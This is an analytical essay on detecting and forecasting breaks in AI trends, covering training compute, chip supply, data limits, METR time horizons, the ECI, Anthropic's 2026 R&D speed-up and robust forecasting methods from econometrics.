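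Lohn and Musser did show that the line could not last. By June 2026, at the cloud prices of the time, a training run on the line would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. *On AI and Compute* credits Ryan Carey with the point that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs, so companies had to keep spending more. This kind of argument can show that growth must slow without using data from after the break, but it gives only a latest possible date. Growth had slowed about four years before Lohn and Musser published.

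### Dating the breaks

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and divided the record into three eras. Until about 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, close to Moore's law. After that it doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began training a few systems with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, and compute in this large-scale group doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1).

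On this account, OpenAI fitted one line across a jump in level, which made the slope too steep. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's, across all 31 of their systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero (December 2017). Without the large systems it was 4.5 months. But the jump can't be the whole explanation, because growth among the large systems also slowed. Training compute for the seven large systems up to December 2017 doubled every 3.0 months, and for later ones every 8.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues also picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a cut-off to match. Other cut-offs gave doubling times between 10 and 12 months for the group.

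In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier, the ten largest systems at any moment. A single line at 4.1× a year fit notable models as a whole as well as any line with a break, but adding a break greatly improved the fit for frontier models. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, frontier growth slowed to 4.2× a year in early 2018, though the break could lie anywhere between October 2016 and August 2019.

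This is much stronger statistical evidence than the ECI provides for its 2024 bend. A model with two slopes beats a model with one by 21 points on the BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, so the likelihood-ratio statistic must be above 21. The standard 1% critical value is 13.2 even when searching nearly all dates for a break, though correlated errors probably raise it.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games. With them included, the estimate of recent growth falls to 3.3× a year, and a jump in the level of compute fits the data better than a bend in the trend.

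Nobody has established the cause. Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 ran experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could catch up quickly until runs above roughly 10²² operations required dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues list as possible causes a chip shortage, the difficulty of building such clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept private.

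### What a test could have found at the time

The 2010 speed-up in compute growth would have taken years to detect. Growth rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, but individual systems scattered around the trend by roughly a factor of ten, and researchers have estimates for only three or four milestone systems a year from that period. A test would therefore have needed three to five years of data, so it could not have detected the change before 2013.

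The jump of late 2015 was easier to spot if the analyst looked at the largest training runs. A single system 100 times above the trend might have been an outlier, but several companies trained such systems over the next two years, so a test on the largest runs would have found the jump by 2017. A test on all systems could have missed it, because the compute used for ordinary systems kept growing at the same rate as before.

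An analyst could have flagged the 2018 slowdown within about a year. If OpenAI's trend had continued, a training run ten times the size of AlphaGo Zero's would have appeared by October 2018 and one a hundred times the size by late 2019, but neither did. The seven large systems had followed their own steep trend line closely (R² = 0.95), so a tenfold shortfall was well outside the normal scatter. But the analyst would have had to compare the trend line with the largest known run on each date, because a regression on record-setting systems misses such a pause. Even then, an undisclosed run could have explained the gap.

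The slowdown in the growth of language models' training compute around mid-2020 was foreseeable. Until then, compute for the ten largest language models had grown much faster than for AI systems in general because it started from a lower level. Once GPT-3 reached the overall frontier, this catch-up growth ended, and the rate dropped to about 5× a year.

The compute trend for OpenAI's flagship GPT models is too short to test. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated from five models that training compute had grown 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4× to 63×, and warned that the figure was very noisy. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone if it had followed the pattern of earlier generations. OpenAI instead used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

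### Training runs are outgrowing the chip supply

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023 and well below the 5× annual growth in frontier training compute. The growth trend in chip supply has therefore already broken, but the break has not yet shown up in the training trend.

If both rates continue, the largest run's share of new chips has to double every year, which makes it 32 times as large after five years. Developers can increase the share to some extent by moving chips from serving customers to training, or from experiments to the final run, and by renting chips that other companies use now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute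 grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in five.

After that, a developer's compute can't grow faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4× annual growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Forecasters can therefore anticipate this break, unlike the shifts Hendry had in mind, but can date it only to within several years.

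A change of definition can also look like a break in the trend, as in Epoch AI's estimates of chip growth. An older estimate gives 2.3× a year since 2019 for the total stock of Nvidia chips, and a later one gives 3.3× a year since 2022 for the stock of all major designers' chips. The 2.5× figure is for new sales. The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that growth sped up and then slowed down.

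### Splitting compute growth into its parts

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the run, and how fully the run uses the chips, which has changed little. On a log scale, the growth rate of compute is the sum of the growth rates of these factors. Epoch AI measured these rates for leading models from 2018 onward.

| Part | Growth a year | Share of growth | What could slow it |
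|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% | Power, chip supply, financing |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% | Gaps between chip generations |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 33% | Better chips and methods arriving during the run |

One can also split the growth in compute into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, almost exactly the measured growth in compute.

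Lengthening a training run eventually stops helping, because a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. If improvements in both make each month of training more valuable at a continuous annual rate g, a run started t years before a fixed deadline produces a result proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI uses algorithmic progress of 3× a year and hardware progress of 1.35×, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. It estimates that run lengths, which have grown 1.4× a year since 2020, will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing made up for it, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

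Power limits the number of chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. The company forecasts low double-digit gigawatts for 2027, and reaching 12 by the end of that year would mean growth of about 2.5× a year. Chips are also scarce, and the price of renting them rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

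Spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead the construction. In November 2026, as technology shares had their worst day in a year, Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance this spending and whether it would pay off. The latest figures on developers' budgets predate that sell-off. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending was growing 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

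A test on total compute can miss a break in one of these parts because developers may offset it. If run length stops growing and they buy extra chips to compensate, total compute stays on trend, but the number of chips has to grow 1.4 times faster than before. Even without an offset, a test on the total is slow to detect a break. Suppose there are five leading models a year, each scattered around the trend by a factor of about 2.5, and the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If run length stopped growing, growth in total compute would fall by 0.15 OOM a year, and the test would need more than three years to detect the change reliably. Someone tracking run lengths directly would see them stop growing at around nine months.

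Some parts also change earlier than the total. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a drop in construction starts this winter would limit the training runs of late 2028. But an analyst who tests every part separately has to accept more false alarms or set a stricter threshold. For example, Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. A break test would probably flag that change, but it reflects buyers moving to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and growth may slow again until the next generation.

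### Data, and what counts as data

The amount of text used in training has had a clear break with a known cause. Training a language model takes roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it reads. OpenAI's scaling research of 2020 had implied that most extra compute should go into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by 3.2 times each. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, at about the same compute.

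The best dataset size for a given compute budget suddenly became almost five times larger. The best growth rate for data also rose. If compute grows 5× a year, data should grow 1.5× a year under the old rule and 2.2× under the new one. Language-model datasets have grown about 2.8× a year, and some of the excess is probably due to developers catching up with the new rule. The trend in total compute did not break, because the revision only changed how developers divided compute. An analyst in 2022 could have used the paper's date in a Chow test without searching for a break date, but would still have had to wait for other developers to adopt the rule.

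The supply of human text also limits the data trend. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion, says that DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrained two of their 2025 models on about 15 trillion tokens each. If datasets grew 2.8× a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three years, around the middle of 2028. Such dates are not very firm. In a 2022 version of its study, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

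Developers have meanwhile reduced their reliance on human text. They train on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. This makes the series harder to interpret, because a token count no longer measures how much human writing a model was trained on. The count can keep growing as long as the developer has compute to generate more tokens.

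Compute figures become ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a small model should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. It also cites an estimate that developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months in 2025. That couldn't last much beyond a year, because reinforcement learning would soon make up most of the total. Forecasters faced the same problem with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to play against itself. Excluding it as atypical was reasonable in 2024, when the leading models learned mainly from human text. That is harder to justify now that developers generate training material for their best models, and excluding it raises measured growth since 2018 from 3.3× to 4.2× a year.

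### Missing compute figures

The trend in training compute may have broken since 2025, but a break would be hard to detect. Our World in Data's highest estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is less than twice the figure for Grok 4, which came out at least eleven months earlier. At Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year, the record should have more than quadrupled in that time. Either growth has slowed sharply, or companies have trained larger models whose compute outsiders can't estimate. Epoch AI's rate is an average since 2020, so one slow year would hardly change it.

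The shortage of compute estimates for recent closed models also means that a change in the trend takes longer to detect. Suppose growth slows from 5× to 2.2× a year, which halves the rate on a log scale. On the assumptions used above, detecting this takes a little under two years with five estimated models a year and about two and a half years with two. These figures assume that the models without estimates are a random selection. Because they are mostly the newest leading models, an analyst could mistake a gap in the data for a slowdown, or miss a real one.

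Company-wide figures are a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, but only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and the 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). These totals also include compute for serving customers and running experiments. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so its total could quadruple while its largest run stayed the same size. Stock-market listings may help, because they can require developers to disclose more. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to report their spending on research compute, which Epoch AI could then compare with the cost of their final runs.

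## Have the benchmark trends broken, and in which direction?

Most measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024, and no major one has clearly slowed since. Growth may have sped up again in late 2025 or 2026, but the evidence for that comes mostly from one developer, one small benchmark and two very high scores in November 2026.

### METR's doubling time

When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it fitted one line to the logarithm of the horizon for models going back to 2019. The horizon doubled about every seven months, and the fit was so close (R² = 0.98) that a single growth rate seemed enough. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so growth can be compared on the old and new versions.

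| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times the long-run rate on the old tasks and 2.2 times on the new ones. Both ratios understate the change, because the long-run line also includes the fast recent models. The top row is identical partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

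The revision made growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 640 days between the two releases, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 159 days, and 59-fold on the new tasks, doubling every 109 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the old and new trend lines aren't fitted to quite the same points.

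METR has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but it has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models look better than they are and the trend line is too steep.

The estimated size of the 2024 speed-up therefore depends on the tasks and the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (December 2025) found that growth in time horizons rose by 40% in October 2024, while growth in the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024.

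Time horizons offer little evidence about any later break. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard that tracks AI progress, puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model at that level solves nearly every task in the suite, so its horizon depends on a few failures, and METR could overstate a further speed-up or miss a slowdown.

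### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether a bent line predicts later data better than a straight one. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were built from straight lines: a single line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all others, and a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curved upward smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve using only the data up to a starting date, measured its errors on the scores that followed, then added one more observation and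 repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the pair of lines predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways. In one, it filled in values for the days between releases so that a cluster of releases would not look like faster progress. But on each individual measure, some of the smooth curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines. Epoch AI therefore could not give a precise growth rate, and a gradual acceleration remains possible.

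Epoch AI also drew the pair of lines with hindsight. In 2026 it knew that reasoning models were a separate group and that the difference mattered, while a forecaster in mid-2024 had no reason to draw two lines. The tests aren't independent either. Each new starting date adds one observation, but all the forecasts made around late 2024 concern the same speed-up. The exercise is good evidence that growth sped up once, but weak evidence about how well the same curve would predict the next few years.

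There are two possible explanations for why the test found no speed-up on WeirdML. One is that developers have not concentrated their recent training on the kind of work it measures, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. In that case, the speed-up on the other three measures is partly a result of what developers chose to train models to do. Those measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The other possibility is that progress on WeirdML sped up too, but the test did not detect it because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

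### When did growth speed up, and why?

The date of the bend is uncertain. Epoch AI's December search put the bend in the ECI at April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The bend in METR's series is no easier to date. If an analyst drops a random fifth of the record-setting models and refits the bent line, the bend falls between the start of 2023 and May 2024 in 90% of thousands of such refits, with the median in April 2024. Epoch AI's date for that series, October 2024, is outside this range.

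A break in April 2024 doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, although OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September and several non-reasoning models from the months in between seem to lie on the faster trend. The search for the break forces the two trend lines to meet, which makes the estimated date too early if the real change included a jump. On Epoch AI's separate lines for the ECI, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the old trend and gained 7.8 points a year on it. Extended backward, the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years before September 2024, in early February. A fit that doesn't allow a jump would therefore tend to put the break in the spring of 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

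It is still hard to say which part of the change mattered. In the same few months, developers started using far more reinforcement learning after the initial training run and let models use more compute to answer each question, and the new models wrote out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI treats these changes as closely related but not identical, and no test on the release dates can separate them.

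The cause matters for forecasts because some of these changes cannot continue indefinitely. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* sees three phases in the series at the stricter 80% success level: slow progress after GPT-4, a rapid climb while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the old slope after OpenAI's o3. On this reading, growth was fast only while reinforcement learning was cheap enough to scale up ten- or a hundredfold. ECI records, however, stayed close to the faster trend line from o3 in April 2025 to June 2026.

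The break also came at different times for different developers. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. OpenAI sped up, overtook its rivals and became the frontier, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The scores on Epoch AI's list support this. The table gives the slope of a least-squares line through the models that beat each developer's own previous best.

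| Developer | Period | Models | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 10 | 14 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 7 | 13 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to November 2026 | 7 | 23 |

(Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both of Anthropic's rows. The last row includes Claude Fable 5.2's 174, which comes from a later version of the index, and without it the slope is 19.)

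OpenAI's first slope is probably too low, because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its release date and the three later models improved on it only slightly. Anthropic's growth was also less steady than its straight line implies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, gained 7.5 points in four months, and growth was then slower until the autumn. Even so, the industry-wide break depended heavily on which developer was leading. An analyst who had followed only Anthropic would have seen fairly steady growth through 2024 and a break a year later.

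### The forecast of a plateau

Haosen Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that growth in time horizons was about to end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. It first fits one S-shaped curve,

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, σ is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The best fit put the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025. METR had earlier considered such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

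The difference comes largely from the scale on which the horizons are fitted. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so going from two seconds to four counts as much as going from one hour to two. Ge and his colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the early models hardly affect their curve. It mostly follows the models of 2025, whose horizons were rising by a roughly constant number of minutes a month.

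The fit also implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes on the old tasks. At the inflection point, in June 2025, σ equals one half, so the curve is halfway to its ceiling. On these tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The curve misses its data by only about five minutes on average, so it must have been near 100 minutes in June. Its proportional growth rate is δ₁ × (1 − σ), so by June growth should have been half as fast as at the start.

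METR's estimates soon passed the ceiling. In December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. In February it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even the low end of that interval, 5.3 hours, is more than one and a half times the ceiling.

Ge and his colleagues based their longer forecast on a second model, however, so a fair test has to use that one. It multiplies an S-shaped curve for base models by another for reasoning, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential line until about July 2026 and then flattens. If the exponential line starts from the last model in their data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, and doubles every seven months, it reaches roughly six and a half hours in July. Opus 4.6 had passed that five months earlier, so both forecasts were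 too low before they diverged.

METR's tasks can't show what happened after July, because the leading models are beyond the range the tasks measure. But the ECI closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon, so if the horizon had flattened, the ECI should have too. Instead, the record ECI score rose 11.5 points between June and November, twice as much as the old trend implied.

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, declared that the plateau argument was refuted the day it appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that kept to the exponential trend. By the time of the post, METR had published time horizons for both models, and Opus 4.6's was well above the exponential line. But the longer forecast did not flatten until July, so models released in February could not refute it.

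Ge and his colleagues offered the plateau only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, and acknowledged that they had tested it just on the data used to fit it. They were right that a close exponential fit to past data can't rule out a plateau. METR gives nearly the same reason for not fitting S-shaped curves. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. That objection applies equally to the 200-minute ceiling that Ge and his colleagues estimated.

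The comparison of fits is the weakest part of the argument. The S-shaped version of the two-part model had a mean squared error of 204, and the exponential version had 2,875. But the exponential version includes METR's simple curve as a special case, so it could have matched that curve's error of 340. The fitting procedure maximised a different quantity, so the reported errors reflect that choice as well as the shape of the curve.

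### A break in research skill at the end of 2025

The most explicit test for a second break concerns a narrow skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight tasks to measure how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a fixed second model writes the code and runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 researchers to do the same tasks and kept the best human attempt at each.

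A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best human needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 2.30, so Opus 5.5 needed less than half the best human's computing time to reach the same score. A single exponential trend fitted rather poorly (R² = 0.82) across models that were at the frontier on release. Jaffe and Sherburn then searched for a break at an unknown date and found one on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it, and fitting a separate trend to each period worked much better (R² = 0.96).

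As short series require, they used a bootstrap to get the p-value, which was below 0.001, and re-estimated the break date in every resample when calculating the intervals. The interval is 6.6 to 54 months for the period before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months for the period after it, so the two don't overlap.

A second measure on the same runs, the performance multiplier, showed no significant break (p = 0.12). It compares final scores, regardless of how long a model took to reach them, and it doubled every 14.6 months throughout. With so few models, this doesn't prove that the trend was steady, but it suggests that models mainly got quicker at reaching good results while their best results kept improving at the old rate.

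Jaffe and Sherburn's method of calculating the compute multiplier could also exaggerate the bend. They compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date. For a 2025 model, that is the human baseline, to which they assigned a date in 2026. Every run that scores below the human's first submission gets the same multiplier, however low it scores. If many 2025 runs scored below that point, the multiplier would understate that year's progress and then rise sharply once models passed it.

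ECI records from December 2025 to June 2026 stayed near the line that began in September 2024, but the index's relation to the compute multiplier changed. The multiplier had doubled for every 15.7 points on the index, and since GPT-5.2 it has doubled for every 4.6. A forecaster who used the ECI to predict research skill would have missed this change even with perfect forecasts of the ECI.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

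A second break would matter most if AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. METR looked for this directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

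The main public evidence is two trend lines on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says that 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind its rivals in 2025 and was partly catching up, or too low if the other developers had tuned their earlier models to these tests.

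The result also depends heavily on the break date. Anthropic had already fitted two lines when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that assessment, reports that the second line's slope is 1.86 times the first's if the second line starts at Opus 4.5. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the ratio is 4.28, with the slope rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. That second line covers about two months, so it mostly measures the step up to Mythos.

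That step is the main alternative to a change in slope. Mythos belongs to a new class of larger models, which could raise the level of the series without changing its later growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone would allow that interpretation but METR's internal models rule it out. Adding them moved the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits well. The forecasts from the two accounts differ more the further ahead they go.

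METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance explained about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Outsiders can't check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the timing. Each developer has so far had one speed-up of about 2×, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. If the first came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the second may be the same change arriving late. That would be a one-off change in pace, and it needs no help from AI researchers. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why AI assistance would account for most of the speed-up a year later, but METR's reasons for that estimate are among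 the redactions.

A further test is how large AI's effect would need to be, which Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on compute and methods, and compute did not grow faster than before, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, labour productivity must have risen by about the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. The match is encouraging, but the staff figure is a self-assessment and the equal split is an assumption. If labour really became only two or three times as productive, most of the doubling would need another cause.

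Other developers may not share the speed-up. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly. A break in one developer's trend changes the frontier trend only once that developer is in the lead, as Anthropic was in November.

### The forecast for November 2026

The ECI allows a direct check because the trend line was fixed before the new results came in. The line, based on the thirteen reasoning-model records up to June, implied a score of about 168 in early November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The line would not have reached 174 until April 2027.

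The miss looks large or ordinary depending on what one assumes about the errors.

| Assumption | 95% range for November | Is 174 inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Records scatter independently around a fixed line | 165 to 171 | No |
| The same, plus measurement error in the new score | 163 to 173 | Just outside |
| Surprises accumulate (random walk with drift) | 161 to 176 | Yes |

The second row uses Epoch AI's error range for Claude Fable 5, about three points either way. This counts some noise twice, because the scatter of past records already includes measurement error. But the highest scores are less certain than the rest, because few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models.

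The slow summer also makes the autumn rise look more dramatic, because a line drawn from a low point to a high one tends to be too steep. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June, and by early August no model on Epoch AI's list had beaten it, although the trend line had moved up to 164. The frontier was therefore slightly below trend before it jumped. From June to November, growth ran at about 27 points a year, close to METR's figure for Anthropic.

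GPT-6.2 Astra adds less confirmation than a second high score normally would. If the fifteen scores were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 1 in 105 chance that the newest two were also the two furthest above the line. But the two models came out within days of each other and took many of the same tests, so overestimating the difficulty of a hard benchmark would raise both scores. METR's findings were also only days old, so an analyst would already have been looking for a break.

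A result at the edge of the range is therefore a warning that the trend may have broken, and the next few records will be more informative. The table shows roughly where the record would stand in early May 2027 under three explanations of what happened in November.

| What happened in November | Record in May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Two unusually high scores, with the old trend unchanged | 175 |
| A lasting jump of six points, with the old slope | 181 |
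| Growth at the June-to-November rate | 188 |

If the record is still near 175 in May, there was probably no break. A score in the low 180s would fit a jump but could also come from a smaller change in slope, since each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Only a score near 188 would let us distinguish fairly well between the last two rows by May.

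## Which forecasts do better when a trend breaks?

Forecasting methods that give extra weight to the newest data usually do better after a trend breaks, unless the weight is so heavy that they start to follow noise. Econometricians call these methods robust devices. They can't predict a break, so they help only with forecasts made once some data from after the break are available.

### How robust devices work

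The simplest device is intercept correction, which adds the gap between the latest observation and the model to every later forecast. Suppose the level of a series has jumped by J, and each observation also scatters around the true line with variance σ². If the old line was accurate, the average squared error of the next forecast is

without the correction: J² + σ²

with the correction: 2σ²

The corrected forecast is right on average, but its error includes the scatter of both the latest observation and the next one, so it is better only if the jump J is larger than σ, the typical scatter. A forecaster can also add just part of the gap. The best share is J²/(J² + σ²), which is half when the jump equals σ and 90% when it is three times σ.

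*postshock* (2026), which presents software for forecasting after shocks, cites research showing that the value of a correction also depends on the forecast horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift. The software bases the size of its adjustment on other series that went through a similar shock. An AI forecaster could try this with developers by using OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to guess the size of a later one at a rival, but a single earlier case is very little evidence.

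A fixed correction doesn't help much when the slope has changed, because the gap keeps growing. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of ever larger errors in the same direction as the sign of such a break. The forecaster corrects for each error as it arrives, and later replaces the separate corrections with a new trend. The first four record-setting reasoning models on the ECI fit the pattern of growing errors fairly well, at 4.0, 8.4, 8.5 and 10.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models.

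Differencing means forecasting the change in a series instead of its level. In its most adaptive form, the forecaster assumes that the series will go on growing as fast as it did in the latest period:

forecast h periods ahead = y_T + h × (y_T − y_T₋₁)

This works after a break because the latest growth already reflects everything that is acting on the series, including causes the forecaster has never heard of and effects that have recently changed. No old average is left in the formula to pull the forecast back. But if every observation has an independent error with variance σ², the variance of the forecast error is

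σ² × [(1 + h)² + h² + 1]

or 6σ² one period ahead and 222σ² ten periods ahead.

A forecaster can also estimate a complex model and then difference it. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that several such transformations turn the model into a naive rule that is often hard to beat.

Smoothed differencing replaces the latest growth rate with an average over the last few periods. Averaging over one period gives the formula above, and averaging over the whole sample gives the ordinary average growth rate. A longer average has less noise but takes longer to adjust after a break.

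The forecaster faces the same choice when deciding how much old data to use in fitting a model. The obvious answer is to discard everything from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often wrong. They split the expected squared error of the next forecast into three parts:

σ² × (1 + B + E)

The 1 is the scatter of the new observation, B is the squared bias from old data, and E is the error from estimating with few data. In the simplest case, the forecast is an average of past values. If the mean has shifted by δ × σ, then B = [δ × v₁/(v₁ + v₂)]² and E = 1/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the numbers of observations used from before and after the break. The table assumes four observations since the break.

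| Old observations kept | B + E after a small shift (δ = 0.5) | B + E after a large shift (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 2.82 |

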